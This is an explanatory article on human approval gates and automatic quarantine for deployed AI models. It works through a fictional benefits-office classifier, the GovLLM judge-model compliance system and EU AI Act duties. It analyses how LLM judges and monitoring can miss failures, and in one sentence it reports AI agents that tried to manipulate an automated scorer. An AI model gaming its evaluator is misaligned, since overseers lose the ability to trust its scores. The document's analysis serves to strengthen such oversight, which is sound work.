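# Human approval before release and automatic quarantine of deployed AI models

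## How a model is released, watched and withdrawn

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data as well as written code. Banks use these models to score loan requests, and public offices use them to sort paperwork. A team trains and tests a model, then moves it into *production*, the environment that serves real users. An organisation can add two controls to this process. A *promotion gate* is a checkpoint that a model must pass, with a person's approval, before it enters production. *Quarantine* takes a model out of service, pending diagnosis, when a monitored score falls below a set threshold.

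Ordinary software mostly changes when somebody changes the code, so its owners can concentrate their checks there. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a synthesis of work on the software development lifecycle, by contrast describes a deployed AI system as a bundle of six things: code, data, the definitions of the inputs computed from that data, the trained model, any prompt, and the environment in which it all runs. The system's behaviour depends on all six, and it can leave its acceptable range even when none of them has changed, because the world that supplies the inputs has. A gate deals only with changes that somebody proposes, so quarantine is used for the other changes and for whatever the gate let through by mistake.

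### One model, from test to quarantine and back

In this fictional example, a benefits office receives 2,000 applications a day. Its classifier marks each one "routine" or "complex". A clerk briefly checks the routine applications and pays them, while a caseworker investigates the complex ones. Version 7 of the classifier, now in production, is called the *incumbent*, and the newly trained version 8 is the *candidate*.

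| State | What happens there | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Engineers try the candidate on past applications, then on copies of live ones | To awaiting approval if it passes; to rejected if it fails |
| Awaiting approval | A named person reads the evidence | To canary on approval; to rejected on refusal |
| Canary | The candidate sorts 5% of applications and the incumbent the rest | To production if its score holds; to rejected if not |
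| Production | The model sorts every application | To quarantine, automatically, if a score falls below its threshold; to standby when a newer version takes over |
| Standby | The office keeps an earlier version ready to run | To production, by rollback; to retired |
| Quarantine | The model sorts nothing while engineers look for the cause | To production when a person releases it; to test, as a new version, if it needs repair; to retired |
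| Rejected | The office keeps the evidence | To test, if new evidence appears |
| Retired | The office keeps the record | None |

Two moves are missing on purpose. Nothing goes straight from test to production, and nothing leaves quarantine for production without a person's decision.

In the spring, version 8 does well in testing and the head of claims approves it. It handles a twentieth of the applications for some weeks, then replaces version 7. In September another team updates the online form, which starts sending monthly income to a model built for yearly income, so version 8 treats every applicant as far poorer than they are. A monitored score falls, the software takes version 8 out of service, and caseworkers sort applications by hand. Engineers trace the fault to the form and correct the feed. The head of claims then releases version 8 again, unchanged.

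Commercial tools offer simpler versions of this scheme. *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, lists three statuses for a model version: pending manual approval, approved and rejected. In AWS's ready-made project templates, changing a version from pending to approved starts deployment. Changing it from approved to rejected deploys the latest version that is still approved, which amounts to a rollback. An approved version cannot return to pending, which leaves no status for a model under diagnosis, so an organisation that wants quarantine has to build it.

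### What the registry records

These states are usually recorded in a *model registry*, a central catalogue of model versions. In MLflow, an open-source tool for managing models, each version has a number, a link to the training run that produced it, and any descriptions and tags the team adds. A team might tag a version as pending or approved. It can also give one version a movable name, such as "champion", and have its applications load whichever version has that name. The team then promotes a new version or rolls back to an old one by moving the name. An earlier MLflow scheme put each version in one predefined stage at a time, such as staging, production or archived.

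The tag is only a label on the record, and the champion name decides which model sorts applications. If an engineer can move that name to a version nobody has tagged as approved, the office can't enforce its approval requirement. According to MLflow, managed services such as Databricks include role-based access controls.

The registry also has to record the input definitions and data transformations that each model depends on. Alenezi points out that rolling back a model may mean rolling these back too, so he treats them and the model as a single unit. Suppose version 7 takes household size in four bands and version 8 uses six. Restoring version 7 without its four-band definition would give a working model inputs it cannot use.

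### What offline tests, shadow runs and canaries can reveal

A *score* is a number the office uses to measure a model's quality or compliance, such as the share of applications it sorts correctly. The *threshold* is the score below which the office refuses promotion or triggers quarantine. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024), a survey of how organisations operate machine learning, finds that teams commonly compare a candidate with a baseline model or with a fixed threshold. The office should require both tests, because a weak current model is an easy baseline to beat, and a candidate that meets a fixed threshold can still be worse than the model it replaces.

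The gate tests a model on a sample of cases, so it can only estimate the model's accuracy. If version 8 sorts 93% of 500 test applications correctly, its true rate could plausibly be from about 91% to 95%, so it could pass a 92% threshold even though its true rate is below it. Alenezi calls a gate statistically sound at level δ if the probability that it accepts an unacceptable system is at most δ.

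Offline tests come first because they are repeatable and harm nobody. The office runs version 8 on past applications for which it already has the right answers. However, *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (Arnold, Boston and colleagues, 2020) describes fixed test sets as expensive to maintain and notorious for going out of date, since production data keeps changing.

In a *shadow run*, the candidate model processes real inputs, but users never see its outputs. In the AWS service described in *Shadow tests*, the candidate receives a copy of each live request, and only the production model's response is returned to the application. This exposes slow responses, errors and faulty configuration. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) offers some evidence that the extra step is useful. In its experiment on upgrades to AI components, shadow deployment found an average of 8 cases of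 unstable retrying and 17 cases of drift from policy per run that isolated "sandbox" tests had missed. The sandbox tests had already found every case in which an upgrade made recovery from failure worse, so the shadow run supplemented them rather than replacing them.

A shadow run changes the test conditions but does not necessarily improve how the results are scored. *PEAR* (2026) describes automated research on an industrial search system, in which candidates move from replayed past requests to shadow traffic and then to online evaluation. The same scoring model grades the replay and the shadow run, so any kind of error it cannot detect will be missed in both. In the benefits office, clerks also don't act on shadow outputs, so the run shows how version 8 would have sorted the applications but not whether clerks would catch its mistakes.

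A *canary release* gives the candidate model a small share of real traffic before it gets the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running reliable services, shows that if a faulty release fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 1%. In the benefits office, that would mean 20 wrongly sorted applications a day instead of 400. But a 1% error rate may look like ordinary noise, so engineers have to measure the canary and the current version separately. Google also warns against replacing the old version outright and comparing the service before and after, because the numbers also change over time, for example between a Monday and a weekend.

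In Google's example, a failed web request is obvious at once, but nobody at the benefits office knows whether an application marked "routine" really was routine until an auditor has looked at it.

### Drift, bad data and late answers

*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and right answers, that can make a model perform worse. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual distinctions between kinds of drift. X stands for what is on the application form, and Y for the right answer.

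- Real drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the form. A new law requires a full investigation of every self-employed applicant, and forms that used to be routine are now complex.
- Covariate drift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays put. A factory closes and its workers apply all at once. The forms look unusual, but the rules for sorting them are the same as before.
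- Label shift is a change in P(Y), for instance a rise in the share of complex cases.
- Data corruption is an upstream fault that alters the recorded inputs, like the monthly incomes in September. The relation that the model ought to learn has not moved at all.

The office should retrain its model on new examples after a change in the law, but not after the fault in the form, since retraining would then fit the model to broken data. Yet Sadeghian and colleagues note that real drift and corruption can look alike to software that monitors only the error rate. Monitoring only the inputs produces many false alarms, according to Arnold and colleagues, because changes in inputs are fairly easy to detect but need not reduce accuracy. The factory closure, for example, could send a model that still works well into quarantine.

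Another difficulty is *label delay*, the time between a prediction and learning whether it was right. If the benefits office's audits take six weeks, its accuracy score on 1 October covers applications only up to about 20 August, and some 84,000 later ones have been sorted but have no audit results. A two-week canary would end before the first audit result came back. Sadeghian and colleagues handle this by running checks on the inputs alone live, and delaying checks that need right answers until those answers arrive. The live checks would show the September fault within a day, because typical incomes would drop to a twelfth of their usual level. The new law might not change what applicants enter on the forms, in which case the office would first see its effect in the accuracy scores six weeks later.

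An organisation could shorten the wait by having caseworkers re-sort a small daily sample by hand, though this would add to their work. Arnold and colleagues instead propose training a second model to estimate the first one's accuracy on applications that have no verdict yet, but the office would then depend on that estimate being right.

### Alert, rollback, quarantine and shutdown

An *alert* notifies a person that something may be wrong while the model keeps running. *Rollback* returns traffic to an earlier version. It works when the new release is at fault but not when the problem is in the inputs, because version 7 would have misread the monthly incomes just as version 8 did. *Quarantine* removes the model from service and doesn't depend on an earlier version being better. A *full shutdown* stops the whole service, including every version of the model.

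Each response depends on a *fallback*, which serves users while a model is out of service. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020), which describes a process model for machine-learning projects, lists an earlier version, a predefined baseline and a rule-based system as options. People can also do the model's work, but their capacity is limited. If the office's caseworkers can sort 600 applications a day by hand, quarantine adds 1,400 to the backlog every day, and applicants wait for money they may need for rent.

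An alert needs a fallback, because the person who answers it at night must have somewhere to send the traffic. A rollback needs a plan in case the earlier version also fails. After a shutdown, the fallback may be paper forms or nothing, and an office that hasn't decided in advance will in effect have nothing. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger et al., 2026), a framework based on work with Swedish companies and public agencies, recommends *runbooks*, which are written guides that name an owner, the steps for assessing the problem, and the fallback or rollback to use.

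### Approving a version and approving a decision

The head of claims approves version 8 once, while a clerk approves each payment to an applicant whom version 8 has marked "routine". People call both approvals human oversight, but the two protect against different things.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human roles by their causal part in a process. A person is a "gate" if no decision can take effect without their contribution, even a routine signature. A person is a "switch" if the process runs by default but they can step in to change it. The same person's role can differ from one process to another. The head of claims is a gate for the release of version 8, but she is neither a gate nor a switch for any single application, because she shaped the conditions in advance and never sees the form. The clerk is a gate for each payment and has no say over the release.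 An engineer who watches the monitoring screen and can stop the model is a switch. On Baum and Laux's reading, the EU AI Act's oversight duty requires a real capacity to intervene, which a signature alone does not provide.

The two approvals also differ in scale. One approval of version 8 covers about half a million decisions in a working year, so the head of claims can spend days studying the evidence, while the clerk has only minutes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving every decision turns into rubber-stamping under heavy workloads, while reviewing aggregate performance reveals harm to individuals late. It recommends combining approval of the system, monitoring with intervention in exceptional cases, and a person's decision on each case that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues,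 2026) draws a similar line between real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, and systemic oversight, which involves watching for drift and retraining or redesigning the system. The promotion gate and quarantine both work at the level of the system, so neither would help an individual applicant whom a good model sorts wrongly.

### What every gate has to settle

Sources differ on who approves a model. Studer and colleagues have subject experts and machine learning experts decide together. Jönsson and colleagues describe both a project manager deciding with a data scientist's support and fully automatic decisions based on agreed service levels. AWS notes that a script can set a version's status to approved based on an evaluation result, so an "approved" status in a registry doesn't prove that a person reviewed the model.

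The approver also needs to know what evidence counts before the results arrive. If the team picks a threshold after seeing version 8's score, it will tend to pick one just below that score. Jönsson and colleagues ask for thresholds agreed in advance and for rollback criteria fixed before release.

An organisation is most likely to leave a gap in its checks when it decides what counts as a change. Alenezi would send every change to code, data, input definitions, models or prompts through the same kind of gate. If an organisation checks only newly trained models, anyone can alter a chatbot's behaviour by editing one line of its prompt, without passing the gate. Checking every change equally thoroughly also has drawbacks, and Alenezi would base human approval on a change's consequences, leaving routine changes to automatic checks.

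A quarantine system stops the model automatically when a score crosses a threshold, but a clerk may notice odd results weeks before any score changes. The office has to say whether she can stop the model herself or must persuade somebody who can. Jönsson and colleagues want each system to have a business owner and a technical owner, and they warn that automatic responses without clear ownership make it hard to trace who was responsible for a change.

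The decision to release a model from quarantine is the one with the least evidence behind it. The model has sorted nothing since it left service, and the audits of its last decisions are still weeks away. Sadeghian and colleagues face a related problem because their system blocks retraining for a time after a rollback. If corrupted data caused the rollback, the block lasts until live checks show clean inputs or a time limit expires. If poor quality caused it, a severe enough decline can lift the block early. The benefits office could apply the first rule to its September fault and release version 8 once incomes look normal again. After a change in the law, clean inputs would not show whether the model's decisions were still correct, so the head of claims would have to wait for fresh verdicts or pay caseworkers to produce some.

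## GovLLM: a published design with both controls

The benefits office eventually learns whether its classifier was right, because an auditor gives each application a one-word verdict. If the office added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, its answers would be harder to check, because there is no list of right answers and an accurate answer can still disclose somebody's illness or push the applicant towards one choice. Organisations in this position often use a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's answers.

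*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes GovLLM, open-source software that bases both a promotion gate and quarantine on such grades. The software is for organisations that run language models on their own machines, such as public bodies that cannot send data to an outside company. Dussert uses the term "compliance fiction" for the belief that a system which passed an assessment once will go on complying, and proposes to measure compliance continuously from the answers users receive. The project is at an early stage. Dussert ran all the experiments on one laptop, and the front page of the code repository, Dussert's *govllm*, shows no published releases.

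### Four zones

A model first enters the *test* zone, where GovLLM scores its answers to synthetic prompts. If the scores meet the thresholds, the model waits in *human validation* until a person approves it for *production*. GovLLM keeps scoring the model there and automatically moves it to *quarantine* if a score drops below a configured threshold. The model is then suspended until someone re-evaluates it. Dussert presents this cycle as an implementation of Articles 9 and 14 of the EU AI Act, which cover risk management and human oversight.

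The cycle has no shadow run and no canary release, so a new model's first real question comes from a user who may act on the answer. This makes the synthetic prompts very important. The project's benchmark has 48 of them, eight for each of six uses, ranging from easy to adversarial. Dussert ran four models through it, and their average scores ranged from 0.913 to 0.928. If the judges marked one answer 0 instead of 1, a model's average would fall by about 0.02, more than the gap between the best and worst of the four.

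Several models can be in production at once, and GovLLM recommends the one with the best compliance score for each kind of use. An optional rule also counts the trend, ranking each model by α × (current score) + (1 − α) × (recent change in score), where the operator picks α between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, a model at 0.90 that has just lost 0.10 ranks at 0.40, and a model at 0.80 that has gained 0.05 ranks at 0.425, so GovLLM recommends the improving model. A declining model could therefore lose its users before it reached the quarantine threshold. Dussert has not yet compared this rule with simply choosing the highest score.

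### An overall score and separate minimums

An operator first chooses a *governance profile*, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each. The weights add up to 1. A judge model gives an answer a score between 0 and 1 on every criterion, and the overall score is the weighted sum:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Suppose the office gives transparency a weight of 0.5, human oversight 0.3 and data privacy 0.2, and its chatbot scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40. The overall score is 0.475 + 0.285 + 0.08 = 0.84, so the chatbot would pass a threshold of 0.80 even though it handles personal data badly. With a privacy score of zero, it would still get 0.76 overall. A drop in one criterion lowers the overall score by the size of the drop times the criterion's weight, so the privacy score has to fall by 0.5 to lower the overall score by 0.1.

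GovLLM deals with this by setting a minimum score for each criterion. If a model falls below any minimum, GovLLM removes it from the pool that receives traffic and flags it for diagnosis, whatever its overall score. With a minimum of 0.60 for data privacy, the chatbot would fail. Dussert calls this check a "compliance gate", but no person is involved, so it belongs with quarantine rather than the promotion gate.

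Separate minimums are better when the criteria represent legal duties, because good transparency does not make up for a leaked health record. However, each additional minimum is another threshold that a noisy score can cross by chance.

### When judges disagree

Dussert compares a profile to a panel of experts. For each criterion, a judge model plays a human role, such as a data protection officer or a security researcher. When several judges grade the same answer, GovLLM calculates the variance of their overall scores (the average squared distance from their mean). If the variance reaches a set limit, GovLLM sends the answer to a person.

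Other panels settle disagreements by voting or averaging. Dussert argues that a split between judges may mark a real grey area in the law, which a person should resolve. The benchmark results partly fit this idea. On most adversarial prompts the judges agreed about as closely as on easy ones, but when a model gave an evasive answer, they sometimes split over whether evasion was a violation. In the most extreme case, Phi-4-mini scored its own answer 0.0 and another judge scored it 1.0. But a split can also mean that one judge is bad at the task. Nobody has yet checked whether lawyers find the disputed answers hard, and Dussert leaves that to future work.

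The formula also compares only overall scores, which can hide disagreement on individual criteria. With the weights above, two judges who both give transparency 0.9 can reach the same overall score of 0.78 when one gives human oversight 0.9 and data privacy 0.3, and the other gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The variance is then zero and no person sees the answer, even though the judges are 0.6 apart on privacy. An organisation that adopts the rule should calculate the variance for each criterion separately.

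A larger obstacle is that GovLLM assigns each criterion to only one judge in production, so there are no other grades to compare. Several judges grade the same answer only in the Arena, a part of the software where operators study the judges. An organisation that wants a person to review disagreements between judges in production has to run several judges on every answer and pay for the extra computing.

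Even then, the rule would miss errors that the judges share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with verdicts from 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, the nine judges therefore carry as much information as about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. A rule that calls in a person only when judges disagree would have missed those errors.

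Choosing more capable judges may make this worse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, against 0.20 among five small open models on the same comparisons. The three large models' errors were correlated even though the models come from different companies. Mixing large and small models helped more than mixing suppliers. Because judges can make the same mistake, a person should also check a random sample of the answers on which they agree.

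### How the four judges performed

Dussert put together 49 cases to test whether judges detect violations. Each consists of a prompt, an answer, and the correct verdicts on four yes/no questions. There are ten cases each for transparency, human oversight, data privacy and non-manipulation, and nine for prompt injection, in which text given to a model contains instructions meant to hijack it. In one transparency case, a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with an anticoagulant, and the chatbot replies that it has checked and sees no problem. A correct judge would find violations on all four questions. The "human oversight" cases test whether an answer advises the reader to involve a qualified person, not whether the office's staff supervise the chatbot.

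Four small models judged the cases with the questions in original, reversed and mixed order. Apart from a few formatting failures, this produced 585 runs and 2,340 yes/no verdicts. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the expected ones.

| Judge model (parameters) | Original order | Reversed | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
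| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

Random guessing would match about 50% of the verdicts. Dussert requires 70% agreement for a judge to be reliable, and no model reaches that on average. Phi-4-mini passed in two of the orders and failed in the third, where its agreement on data privacy fell from 77.5% to 52.5%. Gemma's agreement on transparency fell by about as much when the order changed. The wording of the questions and the answers under review stayed the same, so these changes come from the judges alone.

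Mistral's agreement on each criterion was the same in all three orders. This consistency doesn't show that Mistral judged well, because a judge that called every answer compliant would be just as consistent. In the separate 48-prompt benchmark, Mistral's written reasons clearly supported its scores 92.7% of the time, so an engineer who spot-checked the explanations would have found them coherent.

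These figures are rough. Dussert estimates the uncertainty for a single criterion at about 15 points either way if the four questions in a case were independent, but closer to 30 since they are not. For all 49 cases together, the same calculation gives between 6 and 13 points. Phi-4-mini's score of 69.1% is therefore no evidence that its true score is below 70%, though the gap between it and Mistral is probably real. Dussert also wrote the questions and expected verdicts without outside experts, and notes that experts might disagree about one case, on leaving therapy.

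The paper's best score is 72.6%, for a panel that assigns each criterion to the judge that did best on it. Qwen3 judges transparency and human oversight, and Phi-4-mini judges the rest. But Dussert chose the judges and measured the panel on the same 49 cases, which favours judges that happened to do well on those cases. On human oversight, Qwen3 got 80 of 120 verdicts right and Phi-4-mini got 79. New cases could easily reverse that order, and the panel would probably score lower on them. The panel scored 3.5 points higher than Phi-4-mini alone, and nearly all of that gain came from transparency. *GovLLM*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, gives the panel's lead over the best single judge as 10.9 points, but in the paper that is its lead over the average of the four judges.

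Small changes to the judges' instructions also had large effects. When Dussert added five worked examples per criterion, Gemma gained 11.8 points and Phi-4-mini gained 8.3. Qwen3 stayed level overall because a 43.7-point gain on prompt injection offset losses elsewhere, including 30 points on human oversight.

Using a larger model as the judge may help less when the question is about harm than when it is about general quality. In the comparison by Hossain and colleagues, the three large models picked the better of two answers 92% of the time on a general benchmark, and the five small ones did so 66% of the time. On pairs that tested safety, the large models scored 71% and the small ones 65%. This evidence is indirect, because choosing between two answers is a different task from checking one against a legal duty.

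### How a weak judge hides a fall

Quarantine depends on noticing change, and a judge that makes many mistakes also makes changes look smaller. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation for yes/no verdicts. Let θ be the share of answers that truly comply, q₁ the share of compliant answers that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of violations that it catches. The score that the office should expect to see is

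measured score = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the same relation, which comes from the study of imperfect medical tests. If the judge is right 70% of the time on both good and bad answers, the measured score is 0.4θ + 0.3, where θ is the chatbot's true compliance rate. When true compliance falls 10 points, from 90% to 80%, the score the office sees falls only 4 points, from 66% to 62%.

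| Answers that truly comply | Judge right 70% of the time on both kinds | Lenient judge (passes 95% of good answers, catches 45% of bad ones) | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| 90% | 66% | 91% | 100% |
| 80% | 62% | 87% | 100% |
| 70% | 58% | 83% | 100% |

An 80% threshold would quarantine a perfect chatbot under the even-handed judge, but under the lenient one it would not trigger until true compliance had dropped below 62.5%. So a threshold makes sense only for a particular judge, and replacing the judge can raise or lower the score of an unchanged chatbot. The office should treat a new judge as a change that has to pass the promotion gate.

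A judge can have a high agreement rate and still have this problem. When nine answers in ten comply, the lenient judge gives the right verdict 90% of the time, yet it still shrinks a 10-point fall to 4. The shrinkage depends on q₀ + q₁ − 1, but Dussert reports only the combined agreement rate for both kinds of answer. An organisation that tests a judge should publish q₀ and q₁ separately and include plenty of violations in the test. The smaller fall is also harder to distinguish from chance. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% as reliably as with a perfect judge, the office would need about five times as many scored answers with the lenient judge and more than eleven times as many with the even-handed one.

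The office can also use the formula in reverse. If people label a sample of answers, it can estimate q₀ and q₁ and work out that a measured 62% means a true 80%. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled answers are enough to narrow the true score to a range 10 points wide. That is a manageable amount of work, and GovLLM would benefit from it. But the correction also magnifies random noise. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) explains that the variance of the corrected score grows with 1/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)². When q₀ + q₁ − 1 is 0.4, the typical error in the measured score becomes two and a half times as large. Fiedler adds that graded scores, like the decimals GovLLM's live judges give, have similar problems, although this correction covers only yes/no verdicts.

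A judge's error rates can also depend on which model it is grading, which matters at a promotion gate that compares a candidate with the incumbent. Fiedler tested this on biology questions, where Google's Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, rated Gemma 12.7 points below Qwen because it was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind. A method that used separately labelled answers from each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. The benefits office would therefore need people to label some of the candidate's own answers before each promotion, rather than rely on labels left over from the incumbent.

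The same weakness affects monitoring over time. Only 4 of Dussert's 49 cases are in French. If the chatbot's users switched from English to French, the score might change because the judge rates French differently, even if the chatbot complied as well as before.

All of this treats a judge's mistakes as accidents. But a gate works only if the candidate cannot influence its own score, and incidents in 2026 put that in doubt. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry with the evaluation group METR, describes AI agents that tried to manipulate an automated scorer.

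### From the tested judges to the live score

The agreement figures above come from a different prompt than the one that produces the scores that would trigger quarantine. In the test, each judge wrote out its reasoning and then answered four specific questions. Dussert adopted that format because, with a plain true/false format, small models tended to call answers compliant whatever they contained. The live judge has to give each criterion a decimal score without reasoning first, because that is faster. Dussert did not measure the validity of this version, so nobody knows how often the live scores are right.

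The default settings also differ from the tested panel. According to Dussert's repository page, GovLLM uses Gemma 3 as its judge by default. The paper classes that model as unreliable because its reasons clearly supported its scores only 69.1% of the time. A setting called Auto-assign gives each criterion to the judge that did best on the test cases, but only if the operator uses it. Operators can also switch profiles while the system runs, which changes the criteria and their weights at once. If switching doesn't require approval, anyone with access to the settings can relax the requirements without changing the model.

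Another weak point is that the user interface requests the score, after it receives the chatbot's answer from the server. If another department connected its own software directly to the server, GovLLM would never score the answers that department's users got. The chatbot could then perform badly for them while its score stayed high. An organisation could close this gap by having the server request the scores instead.

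GovLLM keeps recent scores in Redis, a fast temporary store, which deletes them after seven days. It also sends a copy to Langfuse, a logging tool, so the history survives. The paper does not specify which of the two the quarantine check reads. If the check reads Redis, it might find few or no scores for a chatbot that few people use. Within a week, Redis would also delete its copy of the scores that led to a quarantine, perhaps before engineers had finished diagnosing the problem.

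GovLLM normally adds a short instruction to each request telling the chatbot which rules apply. If it cannot reach Redis, it leaves the instruction out and lets the conversation continue. A quarantine check that relied on the same store would have no scores to read during an outage, so the chatbot would stay in service. Because quarantine is meant to stop a failing model, missing scores should at least alert someone.

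Dussert built the drift detection and reports that it runs, but has not validated it on production data. There are no published results on how often it would quarantine a sound model or how long it would take to catch a failing one. Dussert also calls the compliance score a statistical estimate that should not replace a legal audit where the stakes are high.

### Rules that an adopter has to write

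The paper does not specify the period over which scores are averaged. A single answer that scored 0.40 on data privacy might be enough to suspend the chatbot, or it might take a low average over a day or a month. The formula for the minimums does not settle this, because its letter for a kind of use stands for a single answer elsewhere in the paper. The limit for disagreement is also ambiguous. One passage compares it with the standard deviation of the judges' scores, and another with the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. If the limit is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the system would call in a person under the first reading but not under the second, because the variance is only 0.04.

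The human validation step also needs more detail. Dussert requires a person's explicit approval but does not say who should give it, how much of the evidence that person must read, or whether they may approve a model that has missed a threshold.

GovLLM also doesn't specify a fallback for when no model in production meets every minimum. It can send traffic to any models that still do, but a fault in the documents that all the models use could push them all below a minimum at once. The office would have to decide beforehand whether applicants then see an older model, a telephone number or an error message.

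The rule for releasing a model from quarantine is the hardest to write. The paper calls for a "diagnostic re-evaluation" but does not specify the test or the score that would end the suspension. Engineers might just rerun the 48 synthetic prompts, but an unchanged model that passed them before promotion would very likely pass again, even though real users' questions had exposed a fault that the prompts do not cover. The office would need to expand the test to include the conversations that caused the quarantine, and have people rather than the same judge decide whether the new answers are acceptable.

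## The EU AI Act: which duties the two controls answer to

Dussert presents GovLLM's cycle of testing, approval and quarantine as a way to carry out Articles 9 and 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Both articles are relevant to the two controls, but so are several others, and some of those fit better. The European Commission publishes each article of the Act on its own web page, and most of these pages show the text as amended on 27 July 2026.

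### Who has to comply, and from when

The duties in these articles apply to *high-risk AI systems*, those in categories the Act lists. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples, along with some other systems that control access to essential public services. The benefits office's classifier probably belongs in this group, since it affects who gets paid quickly and who faces an investigation. The office could argue that sorting is only preparatory work, for which the Act allows an exemption, but Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. A chatbot that only tells people the opening hours would probably fall outside the group, so its owner would be using GovLLM by choice.

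The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and markets it or puts it into service, and the *deployer*, which uses it under its own authority. The benefits office is both if it built the classifier for its own use. If it bought the classifier, the vendor is the provider and the office is the deployer. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, explains that anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. An office that retrains a purchased classifier might therefore take on the vendor's duties.

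Most of these duties do not bind anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act on 8 July 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk obligations, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and public services, apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I apply from 2 August 2028.

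Incident reporting may be an exception to the postponement. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* gives the two postponed dates for the accuracy rules, but its *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 for incident reports. If that date is right, the duty to report serious incidents starts sixteen months before any provider has to meet the design rules. It is unclear how authorities would enforce the duty in the meantime.

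### Tests and sign-off before release

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to manage risk in a "continuous iterative process" over the system's whole lifecycle. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks, estimate those that may emerge in use or misuse, use data collected after release to evaluate further risks, and adopt measures against the risks it has identified. An office would fall short if it tested version 8 thoroughly and then ignored its audit results, or if it collected audit results but never used them to reconsider its tests.

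A system must be tested before it goes on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. This nearly describes the automatic half of a promotion gate. "Prior defined" rules out picking a threshold after seeing the score. The article does not define "probabilistic", and whether a model passes can depend on how the word is read. Suppose the office requires 92% accuracy and version 8 gets 93% of 500 test applications right. If the measured rate only has to exceed the threshold, version 8 passes. If the office has to be 95% confident that the true rate exceeds 92%, version 8 fails, and would need the same 93% on about 1,800 applications to pass.

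The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act. The draft standard in their *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels.

The human approval step is harder to find in the law. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who must judge it. Article 17 requires a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures. According to the European Commission's *Article 17*, these must cover how the provider manages modifications, what tests it runs before, during and after development, and which managers and staff are responsible for each part. Neither article requires a person to approve every version, though having the head of claims do so would be a sensible way to meet both. On the wording alone,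 a provider could let a script promote any candidate that met the thresholds, as long as its procedures made someone accountable for that arrangement.

The amended Article 17 lets smaller providers scale these procedures to their size, but does not let them lower the level of protection. A vendor with six staff could have one person approve releases at a weekly meeting, while a bank might use a committee.

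### Does approving a release count as human oversight?

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output and stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. To the same extent, they must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

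The head of claims does very little on that list when she approves version 8. The model has not yet sorted a real application, so she has no operation to monitor and no output to reverse. After she signs, she can intervene only if somebody has built a way for her to do it. Baum and Laux's view that the article requires a real capacity to intervene also suggests that her approval alone does little to satisfy it.

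The draft standard on human oversight does too. The contents list in the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has three groups of measures: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs and for moving to a safe state. No heading mentions approval before release. A contents list is weak evidence, and the draft may change, but a standard that treated release approval as a main form of oversight would presumably have a heading for it.

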